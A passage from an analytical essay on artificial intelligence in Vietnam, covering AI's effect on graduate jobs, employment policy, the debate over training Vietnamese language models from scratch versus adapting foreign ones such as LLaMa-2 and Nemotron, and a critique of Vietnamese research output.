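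Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest an explanation close to Ho's account of the knowledge bottleneck. Language models are good at the explicit knowledge found in books, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which is harder to replace. If this is right, the usual way of acquiring tacit knowledge, several years in a junior job, is at risk.

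Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), however, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found that AI had no significant effect on earnings or hours. Economists still disagree about how much of the American fall is due to AI.

For Vietnam, JobOKO's *Ứng dụng và tác động của AI đối với Nhà tuyển dụng* (2025) surveyed 795 employers and 1,021 workers and job-seekers. It reports that 15.6 per cent of Vietnamese firms were trying out AI in recruitment, while 87 per cent of firms worldwide were using it. JobOKO is a recruitment site with a stake in the subject, and the two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing. They suggest that Vietnamese employers were at an early stage of adopting AI in 2025, but they don't measure how many jobs AI had removed.

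The Kasparov line also leaves out the number of jobs available. Skill with AI may decide who gets a job, but if a company that used to need ten people now needs only three, seven will go without even if all ten are excellent users.

### What schools and the state could do

In the 2025 lectures, Ho mostly advises individuals. The shorter lecture has a part on research and innovation policy, but neither lecture proposes a remedy for unemployment and inequality, the risks at the top of his list. The main exception is his 2024 plan for universities, which does not cover schools.

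Việt Nam News' *Education in the age of AI* (2026) reports that schools and universities are changing their curricula, teaching methods and assessment. In *Dạy trẻ AI, người lớn cũng cần học* (Adults need to learn too), Lê (2026) wants schools, families and pupils to share responsibility for making the framework for AI education work. The Turkish result suggests that schools should give pupils tools that hold back the answer, and regularly test what pupils can do without any tool.

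In Lao Động's *The job market in the AI whirlwind*, Vu Quang Thanh, deputy director of Hanoi's employment service centre, pointed out that the Employment Law did not deal with AI's effects on businesses and workers. He wanted the law to include standards for assessing how AI is used, along with support for retraining and unemployment insurance, so that people who lost their jobs could soon return to work. Retraining could help an office worker whose tasks a chatbot had taken over. Unemployment insurance would do little for the group in the American study, because in Vietnam it depends on contributions from earlier employment, which a graduate who has never been hired won't have made.

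## Whether Vietnam should build its own language models

A search found no statement by Ho since ChatGPT's release on whether Vietnam should build its own language models. His earlier writing, from before chatbots became the main subject, deals with the AI the country needed.

In a 2018 essay on VIASM's site, *AI nào cho Việt Nam?* (Which AI for Vietnam?), Ho argued that robots and self-driving cars mattered more to industrial countries, and that Vietnam needed AI that works with data on farming, tourism, transport, health care and government. He said Vietnam had to master techniques from abroad and do its own research on Vietnamese problems, such as getting computers to understand the language. For example, he proposed using AI to search ministry and provincial documents for those relevant to a decision, or to extract particular clauses. An LLM can now do much of this, but Ho had the methods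 of 2018 in mind.

He also recalls that more than thirty years earlier, Vietnamese researchers had tried to build an expert system for diagnosing illness, hoping to send thousands of copies to remote hospitals and clinics. They failed because of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, as did expert systems elsewhere. In the essay Ho calls national, local and company databases the essential infrastructure for AI in Vietnam. He repeated the point in a talk that year, *10 points to AI in Vietnam* (2018), and asked whether Vietnam would be among the losers if a small number of winners took all. He attributed that warning to Sang Kyun Cha, who directed a big data institute in South Korea.

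Ho then worked on official policy. *Analytical report National strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2030* (2025), by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists him and Bui Hai Hung, then head of the research company VinAI, among the 17 members of the strategy's editorial team. The government approved the strategy in January 2021. Soon afterwards, Hanoi University of Science and Technology reported Ho's remarks at the launch of an AI centre it shared with Naver, a South Korean internet company. He said Vietnam needed excellent scientific centres to master important technologies, and called this one such hub. He evidently thought a foreign partner could help Vietnam master them.

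### Training a model from scratch

VinAI took the more independent route with PhoGPT, which it announced in Ho Chi Minh City on 5 December 2023. According to VietNamNet, the company trained the model from scratch on Vietnamese data, without relying on any other model, and made it open source. Training from scratch starts with random parameters. The developer chooses the training text and the token vocabulary, which can fit Vietnamese closely.

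One version of PhoGPT has 3.7 billion parameters and learned from 102 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The formula gives about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations for one pass through PhoGPT's text. That would take roughly 5,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the time, and cost perhaps $10,000 in rent at $2 an hour. GPT-3 comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or 140 times as many. A Vietnamese company can therefore easily afford to train a small model from scratch. Larger models cost more, and a company must also pay for staff and failed experiments, which the formula leaves out.

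Data is harder to get. In a May 2023 webinar reported by VinAI (2023), Hung discussed the difficulty of building LLMs for "low-resource" languages. Vietnamese has around 100 million speakers, but there is far less text to train on in Vietnamese than in English, especially in science and programming. A model trained only on Vietnamese text misses most of what people have written on those subjects.

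On 21 August 2023, Doanh Nhân Plus (2023) had already credited VinBigdata, which like VinAI belongs to the Vingroup conglomerate, with a Vietnamese LLM, and called it the first company in the country to master generative AI. Yet Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2023) wrote in *ViGPTQA* that there was still no effective LLM in Vietnamese, and released their own. The security company BKAV and the browser maker Coc Coc had also promised tools like ChatGPT, but VietNamNet's *Vietnam's big tech firms remain indifferent to ChatGPT* had no further news of either.

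### Adapting a foreign model

Researchers at Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology (HCMUT) and Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMa-2, a model whose parameters Meta had published, on Vietnamese text. They used the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and offered the results free for research, according to HCMUT's *URA-LLaMa*.

Meta had trained LLaMa-2 on 2 trillion tokens, of which only about 0.08 per cent, or 1.6 billion, were Vietnamese. PhoGPT was trained on about 60 times as much Vietnamese text. But LLaMa-2 was trained on 20 times as much text overall, and Meta had already paid for that training. By the formula above, even the smallest version of LLaMa-2 took 37 times as much computation as PhoGPT.

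Fine-tuning can be very cheap. A common method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers, the developer adds the product of two thin tables, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096. Training adjusts only the about 131,000 numbers in the thin tables, less than 1 per cent as many as the layer contains.

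Building on LLaMa-2 gave the Vietnamese team less control, because they could not change what Meta had put into the model and had to respect Meta's licence. Developers also keep a vocabulary designed mainly for English unless they replace it, which takes further training. LLaMa-2's vocabulary often splits a Vietnamese syllable into several tokens, so the same message takes more computation to process.

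To test whether the adaptation worked, the team built an evaluation with 10 tasks and 31 metrics, described in Stanford AI Lab's *Crossing Linguistic Horizons*. The tasks included answering questions, summarising, translating and detecting toxic comments. Such tests can measure whether a model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right.

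The team found that fine-tuning helped models carry knowledge from one language to another. This is the main attraction of adaptation, because a model that learned chemistry from English text doesn't need to relearn it all from Vietnamese. The team also found that larger models could introduce more bias, and that the quality of the training data was crucial, which supports Ho's emphasis on databases however Vietnam makes its models.

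Viettel, a telecoms group owned by the defence ministry, also chose adaptation for its 2026 model, VT-Super-120B-A12B. Báo Hải quân Việt Nam's *Viettel huấn luyện mô hình AI chủ quyền tiếng Việt* reports that Viettel trained and fine-tuned Nvidia's open Nemotron models on Vietnamese data, and that the resulting model is among the most accurate of its size. The name indicates 120 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active for each token. The model therefore needs less computation than one that uses all 120 billion each time, although it still needs a powerful server.

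The navy newspaper's headline calls this "sovereign" AI. The word has some basis, because Viettel can run the model on its own machines and keep customers' data in Vietnam. But Nvidia, an American company, made the underlying model, and Viettel will probably want its next one too.

### Language, culture and security

Tran Viet Hung, who runs the AI for Vietnam Foundation, bases his case for better Vietnamese AI on language. He told VnEconomy (2025) in July that Vietnamese makes up only 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of the data used to train AI models, so their answers often sound unnatural and reflect Vietnamese culture poorly. For example, Vietnamese speakers choose a word for "you" by age, sex and relationship, and a chatbot that chooses badly can sound rude.

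The percentage is less alarming because the training collections are so large. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If 0.5 per cent of a collection that size is Vietnamese, it contains 75 billion Vietnamese tokens, three-quarters as many as PhoGPT was trained on. As foreign companies train on more text, their models can get better at Vietnamese even if its share stays the same.

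A weaker argument came from an expert named Khang, who told VietNamNet that large models answer in English and then translate. An LLM normally produces Vietnamese tokens directly, with no separate translation step. The claim may be partly true, because in 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured English words even when neither the input nor the output was English, which could influence the model's Vietnamese.

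Others are more concerned about security. One expert warned in VietNamNet that foreign companies would learn the thoughts, habits and tastes of Vietnamese people through virtual assistants. In the same article, Doan Huu Hau of FPT, a large technology company, said assistants made in Vietnam would promote national pride. At the launch of the Au Lac AI Alliance in June 2025, FPT's chairman, Truong Gia Binh, pointed to the war between Iran and Israel and said that Vietnam cannot defend itself without mastering technology, especially AI, according to a circulated copy of his speech, *Ra mắt Liên minh AI Âu Lạc* (2025).

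In *Xây dựng hệ sinh thái trí tuệ nhân tạo chủ quyền*, Nguyễn and Nguyễn (2026) define sovereign AI as a country's ability to master AI technology on its own territory. They expect it to protect national data and drive growth. One of them works for VNPT, a state telecoms company that the article promotes. FPT, Viettel and VNPT all stand to gain if the state decides it must buy Vietnamese AI. Their arguments could still be right, but it makes sense to ask what each argument requires.

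Protecting users' data requires Vietnamese servers, and an adapted foreign model can run on them. A foreign company can cut off access to its online service, but it can't switch off a copy that Viettel has downloaded. Vietnam would still depend on imported chips and on new versions of the model from abroad. The best argument for training from scratch is control over content. The government cares, for example, about how a chatbot describes the Paracel and Spratly islands, which China also claims. Fine-tuning can change a model's usual answer, but the old one may return when somebody words the question differently. A developer who chooses all the training text has firmer control, though a government could use the same control to keep out facts it dislikes.

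The state has encouraged Vietnamese models but has not settled how companies should make them. In July 2024 the information ministry issued basic requirements and evaluation methods for Vietnamese LLMs and virtual assistants (Bộ Thông tin và Truyền thông, 2024).

### Cost and foreign competition

The usual objection is cost. VietNamNet reported that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run and that creating a new version cost about $100 million, and Khang spoke of hundreds of millions for an LLM. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million. That figure covered only rented computing time, not salaries, earlier experiments or chip purchases, but it made many people outside the richest companies more optimistic.

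In May 2025, Nguyen Tu Quang, vice president of the software industry association VINASA, said Vietnam was fully capable of building its own model like DeepSeek's or GPT (VietNamNet, *Vietnam can create its own GPT, says Nguyen Tu Quang*, 2025). Two months earlier, an expert interviewed by VnEconomy (2025) had said that "Vietnam should not aim to create another DeepSeek" and should look for niches that the technology giants overlook. Both may be right, since Quang was talking about whether Vietnam could build such a model and the other expert about whether it should.

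Anyone who builds a general Vietnamese chatbot also has to win users from ChatGPT. In a 2023 survey of 1,000 businesses in Ho Chi Minh City, cited by VietNamNet, 48 per cent had already used ChatGPT for work. Foreign companies also compete for Vietnamese data and partners. Báo Bắc Ninh's *Google eyes Vietnamese AI expansion with large language model* reports that Google proposed developing an LLM with the government and local organisations.

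They also compete for people. One of Ho's ten points in 2018 was "No talent, no AI". In April 2025 the American chip company Qualcomm bought MovianAI, formerly VinAI's generative AI division, and Bui Hai Hung moved to Qualcomm. PhoGPT's parameters remain free to download, but people are still needed to train a successor.

From the start, some Vietnamese specialists had recommended building on foreign work. In early 2023 Nguyen Manh Quy, director of Viettel Cyberspace, said in VietNamNet's *ChatGPT and Vietnam's opportunity* that local firms could use the tech giants' core technology to solve local problems those companies would not get to. In another early article Thanh wanted a ChatGPT service under Vietnamese control, but thought Vietnam should apply what others had achieved instead of reinventing it. The Au Lac alliance took a similar position, although its chairman talked of war. One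 of its representatives told VCCI (2025) that the alliance would learn from open-source software around the world and add Vietnamese characteristics.

Viettel's 2026 model is close to what Quy described three years earlier. The leading foreign models now write fluent Vietnamese and are far ahead of PhoGPT in general ability, so the case for building another general model from scratch is weak. Adapting an open model has become more attractive because the ones now available are much better than LLaMa-2. A public collection of good Vietnamese text, which one expert called for in VietNamNet, would help with either method, and foreign developers could use it too.

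### His criticism of Vietnamese research

In the second part of his shorter 2025 lecture, on science policy, Ho complains that many research problems in Vietnam are not yet connected to the great needs of development and the country's "pains", and that Vietnamese science lacks large, focused programmes. He says Vietnam had 91,300 university lecturers and 23,776 people with doctorates in August 2024, and asks how many of them have anything to do with production.

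He gives 315 patents for Vietnam in 2023 and 134,734 for South Korea, 427 times as many. South Korea has about half Vietnam's population, so it has over 800 times as many patents per person. The two figures may not be fully comparable. Vietnam's patent office usually grants a few thousand patents a year, mostly to foreigners, so 315 is probably the number granted to Vietnamese applicants, while the Korean figure looks like a total for all applicants. Without foreign applicants, the Korean figure would still be several hundred times Vietnam's.

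Ho also describes three types of research. Basic research looks for fundamental knowledge, such as a soil map of Vietnam. Applied research uses that kind of knowledge on practical problems, like breeding catfish that can live in salty water. Development research leads to a particular product.

| Organisation | Basic | Applied | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 55% | 36% | 9% |
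| Research institutes | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| Firms | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| Overall | 14% | 23% | 63% |

The figures on the slide are almost certainly old ones for Japan, but the slide doesn't have a country label, so a Vietnamese audience could easily take them for Vietnamese figures. Ho's *Bàn về các loại hình nghiên cứu khoa học và công nghệ* (On the types of research in science and technology), from about 2008, has nearly the same numbers for Japan, and *Đánh giá định lượng kết quả nghiên cứu khoa học*, from about 2010, labels them as research funding in Japan. The older slides list public and non-profit institutes separately, and the 2025 row for institutes is the average of the two. In the 2008 table for Vietnam, Ho left most cells empty or put question marks in them, apart from a figure of about zero for basic research in firms.

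So the table is best read as an example of how a rich country divides the work. Ho adds that China spends only 6 per cent of its research money on basic research and asks why. He doesn't answer on the slide, but in 2008 he wanted Vietnam to value development research more highly and its firms to invest more in research. He also compared the usual research grants to poverty relief.

In the same 2008 slides, he asked how much technology Vietnam should buy or receive from abroad and how much research it should do to make its own, but he left the question open. He showed how a project on the Vietnamese language could involve all three types of research. Models of grammar were basic research, analysing Vietnamese text was applied research, and working out how to build an English–Vietnamese translation system was development.

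The phrase "technological autonomy" also appears in the 2025 lecture, but there Ho is summarising KH01, the official action plan for Resolution 57, the Politburo's December 2024 resolution on science and technology. One of the plan's six "systems" covers industrial development and autonomy in technology. Ho doesn't say whether autonomy requires a Vietnamese LLM.

He also does not apply his criticism of research to language models. His two complaints would lead to different conclusions if applied to them. A national LLM would be the kind of large, focused programme he finds missing, but a general chatbot built to rival ChatGPT would be only loosely connected to the country's needs, since people already have ChatGPT. The document search he proposed in 2018 meets a clearer need, and an adapted model would probably be enough for it.

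Nguyen Ai Viet, a former director of the Institute of Information Technology at Vietnam National University in Hanoi, wants specific AI projects that can fail. In *Essential elements for AI development in Vietnam*, an interview with Huyền Thương (2025), he says that if the goal is just "AI development", any result will count as a success. He also calls data the biggest bottleneck, because different organisations hold it in unconnected fragments. A search system for government documents would run into that problem immediately, no matter who built its language model.
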